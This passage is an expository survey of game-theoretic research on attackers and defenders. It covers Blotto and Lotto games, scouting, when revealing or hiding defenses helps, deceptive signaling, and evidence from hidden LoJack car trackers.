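This example has an exact solution, but many others have only upper and lower bounds. If the budgets are equal and the attacker sees half the forces on every field, it wins between 72% and 75% of the total value. If it sees all the forces, the bounds are 75% and 100%. Exact solutions are hard to find partly because the defender's results don't change smoothly as it moves units between fields, and the game may have no equilibrium.

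The order of moves also matters. In the ordinary Blotto game with full observation, the attacker sees every field before dividing its forces. Here the attacker divides its forces before the scouts report, so it can decide whether to fight on a field but can't move units to a weaker one. *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (2026) studies another arrangement, in which two players fight a common adversary on separate sets of fields.

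### Limits of the scouting model

The most important assumption is that budgets need to hold only on average. This is reasonable for a long series of engagements or a campaign over many fields, but not for a garrison that must fight once with the soldiers it has. A weaker defender's best strategy sometimes requires forces several times its average budget, which such a garrison could not field.

The outcome also depends on how many units the attacker may use after a scout's report. Brethouwer and colleagues considered holding the attacker to the same average number of units with and without a report. The attacker would then win whenever it saw a force smaller than its budget, so the defender would probably alternate between sending nothing and sending far more than the attacker could match. They chose a single budget shared between the two cases because it shows where the attacker can best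 use its units.

Two other papers restrict what the players can do. In *Allocation Games with Caps*, Hart solves Lotto games with an upper limit on the size of each force. *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations* (2026) considers a General Lotto game that limits how one side can randomize its allocation.

Scouts in the model are also unrealistically good. They report the exact size of the force, never make mistakes, and leave the attacker time to respond before the defender can move again. Brethouwer and colleagues suggest studying scouts that spot each unit with some probability or receive false signals. Even an accidental error could make the attacker lose, because it matches the reported number exactly and the true number might be slightly higher.

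### Knowing the values or the risks

An attacker may know more about the fields' values than about where the defenses are. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) studies a contest in which the weaker side knows each field's value and the stronger side knows only the probabilities of the possible values. Neither side sees the other's allocation.

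In their two-field Blotto game, information always improves the weaker side's result, but that side never gets more than half the value. With three fields and budgets that have to hold only on average, the informed weaker side can get more than half. Suppose one field holds all the value and is equally likely to be any of the three. The stronger side has to divide its forces among them, while the weaker side knows which field is valuable and can put everything there, so it faces on average only a third of its opponent's budget. With half its opponent's total forces, it wins 67% of the time, compared with 25% if neither side knew which field was valuable.

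Knowing where the value lies can triple the weaker side's chance of winning, while scouting can only double it. A defender can protect itself against scouts by sending the same force every time, but it can't concentrate on the valuable field if it doesn't know which one that is. With more possible locations, the informed side's advantage would be larger. With equal budgets, the informed side could give up two thirds of its forces for this knowledge and still win half the time, but only half of them for perfect scouting.

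The advantage shrinks when the other fields also have value. A side with half its opponent's budget wins more than half the total value only if each of the two minor fields is worth less than about 18% of the major one.

*Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn, 2026) looks instead at what the attacking troops know. In the model, each defending unit can capture one attacker, and troops refuse to attack if they think the risk of capture is too high. In one example, each side has two units to divide between two fields and chooses each of the three possible allocations with equal probability. In one outcome, the attacking general sends one unit to each field, and the defender puts both units on the left field.

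Troops that know only the generals' probabilities estimate the risk of capture at 5/9. Those that know both allocations, but not which field they will be sent to, estimate it at 1/2. If they also know their own field, the unit on the left knows it would be captured and the unit on the right knows it would be safe. Suppose the troops accept a risk of up to 52%. With only the probabilities, neither unit attacks and the defender keeps both fields. With either of the other two levels of information, the unit on the right attacks and wins its field. The defender is better off here if the troops know only the probabilities, but with a different draw or risk tolerance, it could be better off if they knew more.

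## When a defender gains by showing its defenses

In a zero-sum game, a defender can't gain by letting the attacker see its defenses. The attacker can ignore what it sees, so it does at least as well as before, and anything it gains is the defender's loss. But many real contests aren't zero-sum. The attacker may be almost as satisfied with a target that matters little to the defender, or it may prefer not to attack when the risk looks too high. In such cases, visible defenses can leave the defender better off than secret ones.

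### Steering the attacker

In *Choosing What to Protect*, a defender spends money protecting two sites, and the attacker sees the result before choosing which to attack. The attacker multiplies how much it values each site by the chance that an attack there succeeds, and attacks the site with the larger product. The defender doesn't know the attacker's values, only that more protection at one site makes an attack on the other more likely.

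Suppose the defender loses 1 if either site falls, and the attacker's value for each site is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An attack on the second site has a fixed 80% chance of success. At the first site, the defender can set the chance anywhere from 0% to 80% at no cost.

| Chance that an attack on the first site succeeds | Chance that the attacker picks the first site | Expected loss |
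|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 40% | 25% | 0.70 |
| 0% | 0% | 0.80 |

The defender does best at 40%, even though perfect protection costs nothing. If the first site were impregnable, every attack would go to the second. In the model, if one site stays weak, some level of protection at the other is always too high for the defender's own good.

This works only if the attacker can see the defenses. If it can't, the defender will want to protect the first site completely, because more protection there no longer affects the attacker's choice. The attacker can work this out and will strike the second site, so the expected loss is 0.80, which is 0.10 higher than when the defenses are visible.

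A defender that has spent heavily on minor sites and neglected important ones would do better to keep its allocation secret, because revealing it would steer the attacker toward the important sites. The model leaves out attackers that value a target more because it is well defended, such as hackers who enjoy breaking into military systems.

Sometimes the attacker moves on to a site that belongs to somebody else. In a 2005 summary of the research, Bier suggests that tighter security at the US Postal Service may have shifted some risk to private carriers such as Federal Express. If a new technology made every building of more than 100 stories invulnerable, attackers could choose one with 99. If each site has its own defender, each has a reason to spend money just to push the attacker toward its neighbors, who respond by spending more. Together they buy more protection than a single defender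 would buy for all the sites, and they are worse off in total after paying for it.

### Deterring the attack altogether

An attack usually has a downside for the attacker, such as the risk of retaliation. If the attacker has no better use for its resources and its expected gain at every site is smaller than this downside, it does not attack. In the example with ten equal targets, suppose the downside is half the value of a success. With four guards, the attacker has a 60% chance of success, so it attacks. With five, its chance is 50% and it expects to break even, and with six it expects to lose. The defender can publish these probabilities without revealing where the guards are.

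Deterrence fails if one attractive site stays weak. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018) shows that a defender has to secure all the vulnerable facilities in advance to prevent every attack, which gets expensive as the number of sites grows. In the model in *Choosing What to Protect*, a defender with a very large number of identical sites does best to protect none of them, since an attack on any particular one is so unlikely. The money may then be better spent on making attacks harder or riskier, for example through better intelligence or a credible threat of retaliation.

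Visible defenses can also make an attacker try harder. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let the attacker choose its level of effort. In one of their examples, the chance of damage is *a*/(10(*a* + *d* + 1)), where *a* is the attacker's effort and *d* is the defender's spending. Suppose damage is worth 80 to the attacker and each unit of effort costs it 1. If the defender spends nothing, the attacker puts in 1.83 units and the chance of damage is 6.5%. If the defender spends 1, the attacker raises its effort to 2, but the chance still falls to 5%. If the defender spends 7, the attacker makes no effort.

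### Why money differs from guards

Zhuang and Bier also give a general argument for disclosure. Suppose that when the defenses are secret, the defender settles on an allocation to which the attacker has a single best reply. If the defender announced that allocation, the attacker would reply the same way and the outcome would be the same. If another allocation would draw a reply that is better for the defender, the defender can announce that one instead, so disclosing never leaves it worse off.

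The argument applies to a placement only if the defender doesn't need to randomize. It doesn't cover the placement of four guards among ten targets, because the defender's best secret strategy there is random.

That is often true of money, because a defender can divide it. Suppose the defender has four units of money instead of four guards, and spending a full unit at a target stops every attack there. If protection is proportional to spending, the defender can openly spend 0.4 units at each of the ten targets and stop 40% of attacks, the same share that four hidden guards stop. Spreading the money works even better if the first part of each unit adds the most protection. For example, if spending *x* units at a target leaves the attacker a (1 − *x*)² chance of success, spending 0.4 units leaves a 36% chance.

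Zhuang and Bier assume this kind of diminishing return, which is plausible for locks and walls but doesn't hold for air marshals. According to Bier's summary, if marshals were infinitely divisible, putting a fraction of one on every flight might well be best. Since they aren't, marshals have good reason to hide which flights they are on.

*Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) studies a defender that divides its resources among several sites before the attacker picks one. The defender always has a best allocation that involves no randomizing. This allocation minimizes the attacker's best payoff, even though the game isn't zero-sum. If several sites are then equally attractive to the attacker, it strikes the one where an attack harms the defender least.

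In the earlier example, two targets are worth 3 and 1 to the attacker. Suppose the defender divides one unit of money between them, with protection proportional to spending. If it puts 3/4 on the first and 1/4 on the second, the attacker expects 0.75 from either. If the defender would lose 10 from the fall of the first target and 2 from the fall of the second, it loses 2.5 on average when the first is attacked and 1.5 when the second is. By moving a little money from the second to the first, the defender can make the attacker strictly prefer the second, which keeps the defender's average loss at about 1.5.

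If the attacker can't see the allocation, that sliver has no effect on its choice. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes the first target one time in six, just often enough to give the defender no reason to move money. The defender then loses 1.67 on average, so being seen reduces its average loss by about 0.17 in this example. *A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* analyzes a similar contest in which the defender doesn't know what the sites are worth to the attacker.

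### Moving first when shares follow spending

In the Colonel Blotto games of the last section, the side with the larger force on a field wins all of its value. In the lottery version, each side gets a share of the value equal to its share of the total spending there, so a side that spends 1 against 3 gets a quarter. This version suits contests such as advertising, where slightly outspending a rival doesn't take away all its customers.

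If both sides value the fields in the same proportions, revealing an allocation makes no difference, because each side's best strategy is to divide its budget in proportion to those values whether or not the other side can see it. With equal budgets and ten equal fields, a side that reveals its allocation still gets half the total value, whereas in the winner-take-all game it would keep only one field.

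*Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2025) analyzes a game in which the two sides value the fields differently. One side, the leader, commits to an allocation, and the other, the follower, responds. The result is the same as if they had moved simultaneously in only two cases. Either the ratio of the leader's value to the follower's is the same on every field, or the fields fall into two groups, each with its own ratio, and the leader's budget is a particular multiple of the follower's.

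The paper's example has two fields, worth 1 and 5 to the leader and 1 and 0.5 to the follower. The follower's budget is 1.

| Leader's budget | Does the follower see the leader's allocation? | Leader's spending on the two fields | Follower's spending on the two fields | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 0.025 and 0.475 | 0.340 and 0.660 | 2.161 | 1.223 |
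| 0.5 | Yes | 0.136 and 0.364 | 0.559 and 0.441 | 2.458 | 1.079 |
| 2 | No | 0.667 and 1.333 | 0.833 and 0.167 | 4.889 | 0.611 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.543 and 1.457 | 0.847 and 0.153 | 4.915 | 0.657 |

With half the follower's budget, the leader gains 14% by being seen. It spends more on the field it cares less about, which draws the follower there and away from the field worth 5. With twice the follower's budget, the leader spends more on the field worth 5, and the follower shifts to the other. Both sides end up better off, though the leader gains only 0.5%. When the leader has about 1.7 times the follower's budget, it makes no difference whether the follower is watching.

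A leader with a large budget can never gain much from being seen. When both sides move at once, the leader could divide its budget in the same proportions as the follower and get the same share of every field. With twice the follower's budget, that share is two thirds, so no commitment could raise the leader's payoff by more than half. A leader with a small budget has more room to improve. If its budget is very small and the follower hardly cares about one of the fields, moving first can multiply the leader's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor.

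### Announcing a commitment to one field

Armies sometimes show their strength to persuade an enemy not to fight. In *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021) study when this helps the side that does it. One side can publicly place forces on a field before the game starts. The opponent then either matches that force and takes the field, or withdraws and loses it. Both sides compete for the remaining fields with the forces they have left.

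If both sides value the fields equally, the weaker side never gains by announcing a commitment. The stronger side can gain, but only if it commits more than the opponent's entire budget to a single field that is valuable enough. Suppose it has 1.5 times the opponent's budget. Without a commitment, it wins two thirds of the total value. If it commits just over two thirds of its forces to one field, the opponent has to withdraw from that field. The stronger side is then outnumbered two to one on the other fields and wins a quarter of their value. It gains overall if the field it committed to is worth more than 5/9 of the total. If that field is worth 80%, the stronger side wins 85% of the total value instead of 67%.

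The required value of the field is highest when the budget ratio is 1.5. A side with at least twice its opponent's budget gains if the field's share of the total value exceeds the opponent's budget divided by its own. A side with four times the budget therefore gains if the field is worth more than a quarter of the total.

I would not read too much into the stronger side's gain, because it depends on a change in the rules. 

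In an ordinary General Lotto game, the opponent could answer a force slightly larger than its average budget by matching it nearly every time and sending nothing otherwise. In the example, it would then win almost all of the field worth 80%. The model rules this out by making the opponent match from its actual budget or withdraw. If budgets are fixed, the stronger side gains nothing by announcing its force, because it can take the field just as surely by sending the same force in secret.

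The case for a gain is stronger when the two sides value the fields differently. A side can then commit forces to the field it wants most, and the opponent may concede that field because it prefers another. Even a weaker side can benefit. Some of these games have several equilibria. In one example, a commitment improves on the second-best equilibrium by up to 20% but hardly improves on the best, so it is mainly useful for avoiding a bad outcome.

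A weaker side can also gain by showing its defenses if its opponent has someone else to fight. *When showing your hand pays off* gives the example of two companies that face the same hacker but don't cooperate. If one announces that it has committed resources to some of its servers, the hacker may put more effort into attacking the other, as visible protection steered the attacker in the example of the two sites. Announcing that it will leave part of its budget unused never helps a company.

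### Revealing part of the placement

A defender with indivisible guards can gain by revealing some, but not all, information about where they are. Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues give an example with air marshals in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*. Suppose there are nine marshals for 20 equally important flights, so each flight has a 45% chance of having a marshal. If the attacker strikes a flight without a marshal, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 2. If it strikes a flight with a marshal, the attacker loses 1 and the defender gains 1. If it stays away, both get 0.

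An attacker that knows only the probabilities expects to gain 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.1, so it attacks. The defender expects −2 × 0.55 + 0.45, or −0.65. One more marshal would raise coverage to 50% and remove the attacker's reason to attack.

Suppose the attacker has chosen a flight and boarded it, and the crew can make an announcement before the attacker acts. The crew always makes it if there is a marshal on board, and 9 times out of 11 if there isn't. The attacker knows this rule. The crew makes the announcement on 90% of flights, and half of those have a marshal, so an attacker who hears it expects to gain nothing by attacking and can just as well not attack. On the other 10% of flights, the crew says nothing, so the attacker knows there is no marshal and attacks, and the defender loses 2. The defender's expected payoff rises from −0.65 to −0.2.

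The attacker's expected payoff is still 0.1. The defender gains by preventing attacks that would have given the attacker nothing on average but reduced the defender's payoff by 0.5 each. With *n* − 1 marshals for 2*n* flights, the defender's expected loss falls from 0.5 + 3/(2*n*) to 2/*n*, so the improvement can be very large when there are many flights.

The crew could truthfully say that half of the flights with this announcement carry a marshal. But the attacker has to believe that the crew follows the rule, and the defender is always tempted to make the announcement on every flight. If it did, the announcement would carry no information and the attacker would go ahead as before.

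The defender can also leave a margin for error. Under the original rule, an attacker that hears the announcement is indifferent between attacking and not attacking, so a slightly bolder attacker would attack. If the crew makes the announcement on only 67% of flights without a marshal, 55% of the flights with an announcement have a marshal. An attacker that hears the announcement then expects to lose 0.1 by attacking. The defender's expected payoff is −0.36, which is much better than −0.65.

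Xu and colleagues show when such a rule helps by comparing two ratios. The defender's ratio is its loss from a successful attack divided by its gain from a failed one. The attacker's ratio is its gain from a successful attack divided by its loss from a failed one. If the attacker would otherwise attack, the defender gains from such a rule when its own ratio is higher. In the example, the defender's ratio is 2 to 1 and the attacker's is 1 to 1. If the ratios are equal, as in any zero-sum game, no rule helps. If the attacker would otherwise stay away, a defender with the lower ratio can sometimes gain by luring it into an attack that is likely to fail.

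Timing also matters. The attacker in this example hears about only one flight, too late to choose another. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies an attacker that hears the message before picking a target. In that case, if the placement of guards is the defender's only secret, the defender does best to say nothing, because any hint about the guards' locations also helps the attacker find an unguarded target.

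But the defender may benefit from revealing other secrets. In their example, a reserve has two lowland pastures and two mountain pastures. Two rhinos graze either in the lowlands or in the mountains, one on each pasture, and they choose the lowlands 55% of the time. A ranger knows where they are and guards one of the two occupied pastures at random. A poacher gains 2 by killing an unguarded rhino, loses 1 if the ranger catches it, and loses 0.5 if it goes to an empty pasture. The reserve loses 10 for each rhino killed.

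If the ranger never sends a message, the poacher goes to the lowlands, where it expects to gain 0.05, and the reserve's expected loss is 2.75. Suppose instead that the ranger issues a public warning whenever the rhinos are in the mountains, and 9 times out of 11 when they are in the lowlands. After a warning, the rhinos are equally likely to be in either place, so the poacher expects to gain nothing and stays at home. On the 10% of days without a warning, the poacher knows that the rhinos are in the lowlands, and the reserve expects to lose 5. The reserve's overall expected loss is therefore 0.5.

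Rabinovich and colleagues also simulated about 2,500 random games and found that disclosure helped more when the defender had more to reveal and the two sides' interests were less opposed. Their reported percentage gains are hard to interpret because they depend on a constant they added to all the payoffs. No people played the attacker in these simulations, so the results don't show whether real poachers would draw the right conclusion from a warning.

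### If the attacker sees the defenses imperfectly

All these gains depend on the attacker responding to what the defender has done. The economist Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that even a tiny chance that the second player misreads the first player's move can eliminate the advantage of moving first.

Suppose a guard costs the defender 5. An attack causes the defender a further loss of 6 without a guard and 3 with one. The attacker gains 1 by attacking without a guard present and loses 1 with one. If the attacker can see perfectly whether there is a guard, the defender hires one, the attacker stays away, and the defender loses 5 in total. If the attacker sees nothing, hiring a guard for 5 would save the defender only 3, so it leaves the post empty, the attacker strikes, and the defender loses 6.

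Now suppose the attacker's observation is wrong 1% of the time. If the defender always hired a guard, an attacker that knew this would treat any sighting of an empty post as an error and stay away. The defender could then dismiss the guard and save 5, so always hiring a guard isn't an equilibrium. Never hiring a guard is an equilibrium, because the attacker treats any sighting of a guard as an error and strikes anyway. Bagwell showed that if neither side randomizes, the only equilibria with noise are those of the game in which the second player sees nothing.

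Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the game also has an equilibrium in which the players randomize and the first player keeps nearly all of its advantage. In the example, the defender hires the guard 99% of the time. The attacker stays away if it sees a guard and strikes about 85% of the time if the post looks empty. A post that looks empty is then equally likely to be empty or guarded, so the attacker is indifferent between striking and staying away. The defender's expected cost is about 5.03, hardly more than with perfect observation.

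This second equilibrium seems more realistic for defenses in plain view. In the first, the attacker is so certain the defender wouldn't pay for a guard that it disregards a sighting that is right 99% of the time. Noise matters even less if the defender would choose the same distribution whether or not the attacker was watching, as Korzhyk and colleagues found for many security games. Such a defender gains nothing by departing from its commitment, so the attacker can rely on that commitment without checking.

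### Misjudging what the attacker wants

A defender that steers an attacker must know roughly what the attacker wants. In *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015) find that secrecy can be the more robust choice when the defender gets this wrong. If a terrorist values the targets much more than the government believes, a government that shows its defenses may waste money by overprotecting the most valuable targets. If the terrorist values them much less, the government may suffer more damage because it left the less valuable targets undefended.

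The example with one unit of money and two targets shows how quickly the advantage can disappear. The defender put about 3/4 of the money on the first target because it believed that the targets were worth 3 and 1 to the attacker. If the first is actually worth 3.6, the attacker expects 0.9 from attacking it and only 0.75 from attacking the second. It therefore attacks the first, and the defender loses 2.5 instead of 1.5.

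The defender can protect itself against this without hiding anything. If it puts 80% of the money on the first target, the attacker will still prefer the second unless it values the first more than four times as much. The defender's expected loss from a strike on the second target is 1.6. If the defender instead puts 5/6 of the money on the first target, its expected loss is 1.67 wherever the attacker strikes, so it doesn't need to know the attacker's values. Its expected loss would be the same if it kept its allocation secret from an attacker whose values it had judged correctly.

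## Hiding the size of the defense and the weakness of targets

Showing the defenses works best when the attacker already knows everything else about the defender, but often the attacker doesn't. The defender may have more guards than anyone can see, or a site with a serious flaw that only its own engineers know about. The defenses it shows can reveal these facts, so the defender may do better to hide some of its guards or even to leave the flaw alone.

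### Spending that reveals a weakness

In Powell's model, a defender divides its resources between two sites before the attacker picks one. Only the defender knows how vulnerable one of the sites is, but the attacker can see the spending and draw conclusions from it.

Suppose a defender has two equally valuable sites and can upgrade only one. An attack on the first site succeeds 20% of the time if the site is sound and 80% of the time if it has a hidden flaw. The attacker knows only that one in ten such sites has the flaw, so it expects to succeed there 26% of the time. An attack on the second site succeeds 50% of the time. The upgrade lowers the attacker's chance of success by 20 percentage points at whichever site gets it.

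If the first site is sound, the defender upgrades the second. The attacker still strikes the second site, because its chance of success is 30% there and 26% at the first. A defender whose first site is flawed would like to upgrade it, but if only such defenders did so, the attacker would infer the flaw from the upgrade. It would then strike the first site and succeed 60% of the time, since the upgrade only partly makes up for the flaw. The defender does better to upgrade the second site, as it would if the first were sound, and lose 30% of the time.

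| Site with the upgrade | What the attacker concludes about the first site | Site it strikes | Success if the first site has the flaw | Success if the first site is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Nothing | Second | 30% | 30% |
| First | It has the flaw | First | 60% | 0% |
| First | It is sound | Second | 50% | 50% |

Game theorists call the two kinds of defender "types" and say that the types "pool" when they act alike. Pooling is stable only if neither type gains by acting differently. A defender with a sound site should not expect to gain by upgrading it as a bluff, in the hope that the attacker will take the upgrade for a sign of weakness and waste its attack there. The attacker can work out that a defender with the flaw never gains from this upgrade, because it would lose at least 50% of the time instead of 30%. The attacker should therefore conclude that the site is sound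 and strike the second one, which leaves the defender worse off than if it had not bluffed.

Powell finds that the need for secrecy generally outweighs the need to fix a weakness if an extra dollar spent on protection does no more good at a more vulnerable site than at a less vulnerable one. The example meets this condition because the upgrade has the same effect at every site.

If extra protection reduces the risk more at vulnerable sites, the defender may do better to fix them. Suppose 30% of attackers strike the first site whatever they see, and the rest choose as before. A defender that ignores its flaw now loses 45% of the time (80% against the determined attackers and 30% against the others), compared with 60% if the upgrade revealed the flaw. But if the upgrade lowered the chance of a successful attack at a flawed site from 80% to 10%, the other attackers would go to the second site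 even if they understood why the defender had bought it. The defender would then lose 38% of the time, so it should fix the flaw openly.

Pooling also leaves the flaw in place. An attacker who learns about the flaw some other way succeeds 80% of the time, instead of 60% after the upgrade. In the original example, ignoring the flaw is better only if the chance of such a discovery is below 60%.

### A second patrol in plain clothes

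Guo and colleagues study a defender that can hide some of its resources but can't pretend to have more than it has. For example, a small police station protects three districts. An attacker gains 12 from attacking district A or B when it is unpatrolled, 2 from attacking district C when it is unpatrolled, and nothing from attacking a patrolled district. The police lose whatever the attacker gains. They have one patrol on half of all days and two on the other half.

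Suppose the police reveal both the number of patrols and the probabilities. With one patrol, they divide its time equally between A and B, and lose 6 on average. With two, they cover A and B each seven eighths of the time and C a quarter of the time. The attacker then expects to gain 1.5 from attacking any district.

Now suppose the police always hide the second patrol when they have one. The attacker sees one patrol every day, so it can't tell whether there is a second. The police still divide a single patrol's time between A and B, but when they have two patrols, they cover both A and B all the time and leave C open. The attacker expects 3 from A or B and only 2 from C, so it strikes A or B.

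When the police have two patrols, the attack always fails, so they lose nothing, compared with 1.5 under openness. With one patrol, they still lose 6. The average loss over all days falls from 3.75 to 3.

The trick works because the police are short of patrols on many days. If they have one patrol with probability *p*, the attacker expects 6*p* from A or B, so it prefers C if *p* is below one third. A force that nearly always has two patrols therefore can't keep leaving C unguarded. Secrecy is also worse for the police than openness if the attacker learns about the second patrol, because it would then strike C and gain 2, compared with 1.5 if the police disclosed how many patrols they had.

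### When openness about numbers is better

Guo and colleagues then change one payoff so that the police gain 8 if they catch the attacker in district C. With two patrols and an open commitment, the attacker still expects 1.5 in every district, so it is willing to strike C. The police have a patrol there a quarter of the time, so they expect 8/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 0.5 from an attack on C. If they hide the second patrol, the attacker stays in A and B and the police get 0, as before.

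The police can break the tie in favor of C by moving a little coverage from C to the other two districts. This is better than hiding the patrol only if a catch in C is worth more than 6 to them.

Guo and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, hiding resources is never worse for the defender than committing openly, however many resources it has. This holds in every equilibrium of the game with hidden resources, because the defender can still use its best open distribution and guarantee itself the same result. It may do better, because an attacker that doesn't know the defender's resources can't tailor its attack to them.

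This guarantee doesn't hold when the game isn't zero-sum, because the defender may then depend on the attacker choosing a particular target or not attacking at all. In the earlier example of deterrence, each attack reduces the attacker's payoff by half the value of a success, whether or not it succeeds, and six guards on ten equal targets deter it. If the defender shows only four of the guards, the attacker may well attack.

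Secrecy can also be worthless in a zero-sum game. With ten equal targets, hiding a guard doesn't change where the attacker strikes. More generally, Guo and colleagues prove that if the same targets are worth attacking however many resources the defender has, there is an equilibrium in which secrecy is no better than open commitment.

In randomly generated games with 20 targets and one to eight guards, a parameter set how closely the two sides' payoffs were opposed, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (zero-sum). Secrecy was better on average when the parameter was above about 0.93. Defenders with an average number of guards gained least from secrecy, because the attacker was in effect planning for an average defender. In zero-sum games, the secret strategy also held up well when the two sides' estimates of the payoffs differed by up to 20%, or when the attacker picked a target at random up to 20% of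 the time.

Guo and colleagues conclude that both secrecy and open commitment have a place in security policy. They consider most security problems close to zero-sum, but a threshold of 0.93 is high, and the cost of an attack or its propaganda value could easily move a real contest below it. However, the comparison favors openness by assuming that the attacker learns the open distribution perfectly. The results are probably more useful for explaining why police forces use both uniforms and plain clothes than for deciding which a particular force should choose.

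Armies can hide their size in the same way. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty*, solve a game in which one side knows both budgets and the other knows only its own.

### Truth, silence and lies

In *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011), the defender can give correct information about its defenses, false information or none. *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland-Security Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2010) reviews possible reasons for hiding or misstating defenses.

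Their work suggests that the defender should always tell the truth about its current choice if the attacker already knows everything else about the defender and telling the truth costs less than silence or lying. This holds even if the attacker has private information. Silence or a lie can be better only if the defender has other private information, such as how much it values a target or what its defenses cost.

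*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) extends the model to several periods. In each period, the defender pays for either police patrols or something lasting, such as a wall. It then discloses its choice, falsely claims to have made the other one or stays silent. Telling the truth costs nothing, silence costs 1 and lying costs 2. An attack succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the strength of the defense. Patrols have a strength of 2 but last only one period. A wall has a strength of 1 when new and adds 0.5 to the defense in the next period.

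In one of their examples, the target is worth 20 to both sides and an attack costs the attacker 8. Nine in ten defenders can use patrols at no extra cost. For the rest, patrols cost 4, perhaps because the public dislikes them. An attack against patrols succeeds a third of the time, so it is worth 6.67, less than it costs, and the attacker stays away. An attack against a new wall succeeds half the time, so it is worth 10, more than it costs.

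The tenth defender builds a wall and says that it has hired patrols. An attacker that hears "patrols" expects an attack to be worth 0.9 × 6.67 + 0.1 × 10, or 7, and stays away. The lie costs the defender 2. Real patrols would have cost it 4, and admitting to the wall would have brought an attack with an expected loss of 10. In the second period, the attacker finds out about the wall. By then the defender has built more, and the combined strength of 1.5 makes an attack worth only 8, no more than it costs, so the defender can tell the truth.

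The lie is safe because most defenders who claim to have patrols really do have them. If more than 40% of these claims were false, an attack would be worth more than 8 and the attacker would ignore the claim. The defender lies in both periods in a version where an attack costs 9 and the attacker never learns what the defender did in the first period.

Their examples of silence are less convincing. In one, a strong defender's patrols are twice as effective as a weak one's, and an attack costs 4. The weak defender announces its patrols, while the strong one says nothing in the first period to set itself apart. The attacker recognizes it as strong and doesn't attack it in the second. But a weak defender could also say nothing, losing 1 but avoiding a second attack with an expected loss of 6 after discounting. The solution method rules this out by assigning a very large loss to any weak defender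 that the attacker takes for a strong one. Without that assumption, silence couldn't identify strong defenders, because weak ones could stay silent for the same loss.

When an attack costs 6, Zhuang and colleagues allow for copying. The weak defender stays silent a third of the time, and the attacker strikes silent defenders 85% of the time. However, these odds make the weak defender indifferent about staying silent only if it ignores the second period.

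What the defender says matters only when the cost of an attack is in a middle range. The attacker always strikes if the cost is low and never strikes if it is high. Even within the middle range, Zhuang and colleagues found few cases of secrecy or lying, far fewer than their frequency in real life would suggest. They suspect that the model's assumptions are too strong, since its players are fully rational and know that their opponents are too. The search also mostly left out randomized strategies, and including them might have produced more cases. The model doesn't include a reputation for honesty, which a defender caught lying would presumably lose.

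### Hidden trackers in American cars

Some field evidence on hidden protection comes from car theft. LoJack is a radio transmitter that installers hide in one of many places in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow the signal. Nothing on the outside of the car shows that it has one, so a thief has to treat all similar cars as equally risky.

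*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that auto theft dropped sharply where LoJack was available, while other crimes hardly changed. LoJack started in Massachusetts in 1986 and was in 12 markets by the end of 1994. The study covers 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, with data on the local economy, policing and the age of the population.

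In central cities, every three LoJacks prevented about one theft a year, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The device doesn't make an owner's car any less likely to be stolen than the car parked next to it. Owners benefit mainly after a theft, because the police recover 95% of cars with LoJack, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall, and the average loss is $1,000 instead of $4,000. These direct benefits to owners and insurers are less than a tenth of the total. The rest goes to all the car owners whom thieves leave alone. Ayres and Levitt estimate that in high-crime areas, an additional LoJack was worth fifteen times its cost to society, which means that far too few people buy one.

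The effect is surprisingly large, given that only about 2% of cars had a LoJack five years after it came to a city. Someone who steals a single car runs little risk of taking one with the device, but many stolen cars go to chop shops, which take them apart and sell the pieces. *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, calculates that if 3% of cars have the device, a shop that handles 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one that has it, and a shop that handles 100 has a 95% chance. The transmitter can then lead the police to the whole operation. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack helped the police break up 53 chop shops.

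The size of the effect is less certain. LoJack tended to enter cities with more car theft, about 18 a year per thousand people compared with 12 in the whole sample, and theft in high-crime cities might have fallen anyway. Crime rates were also changing quickly in those years. According to the NBER summary, theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area after LoJack arrived, but these figures include the effects of everything else that changed.

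### Trackers that thieves knew about

In Mexico, Ford had exclusive use of LoJack for several years and installed it free in every new car of certain models, starting in 2001. The program covered four states, and Ford dealers advertised which models were included. The transmitters were as well hidden as in the United States, but a thief could tell from a new car's model and state whether it had one.

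Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare theft rates before and after the LoJack program for each model in each state, allowing for local trends. A simple comparison between states with and without LoJack would have been misleading, because thefts might have moved from one group to the other. Buyers had little reason to cross state lines for a LoJack, because Ford charged the same price everywhere and the recovery service worked only in the four states.

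The risk of theft for cars with LoJack fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. In states without the program, thefts of the same models rose by 52%, or about 22 a year. So 18% of the thefts that LoJack prevented moved elsewhere. In states within about 320 kilometers of the program, the risk for these models rose by 156%. This pattern suggests that many thieves were supplying a market for parts from particular models.

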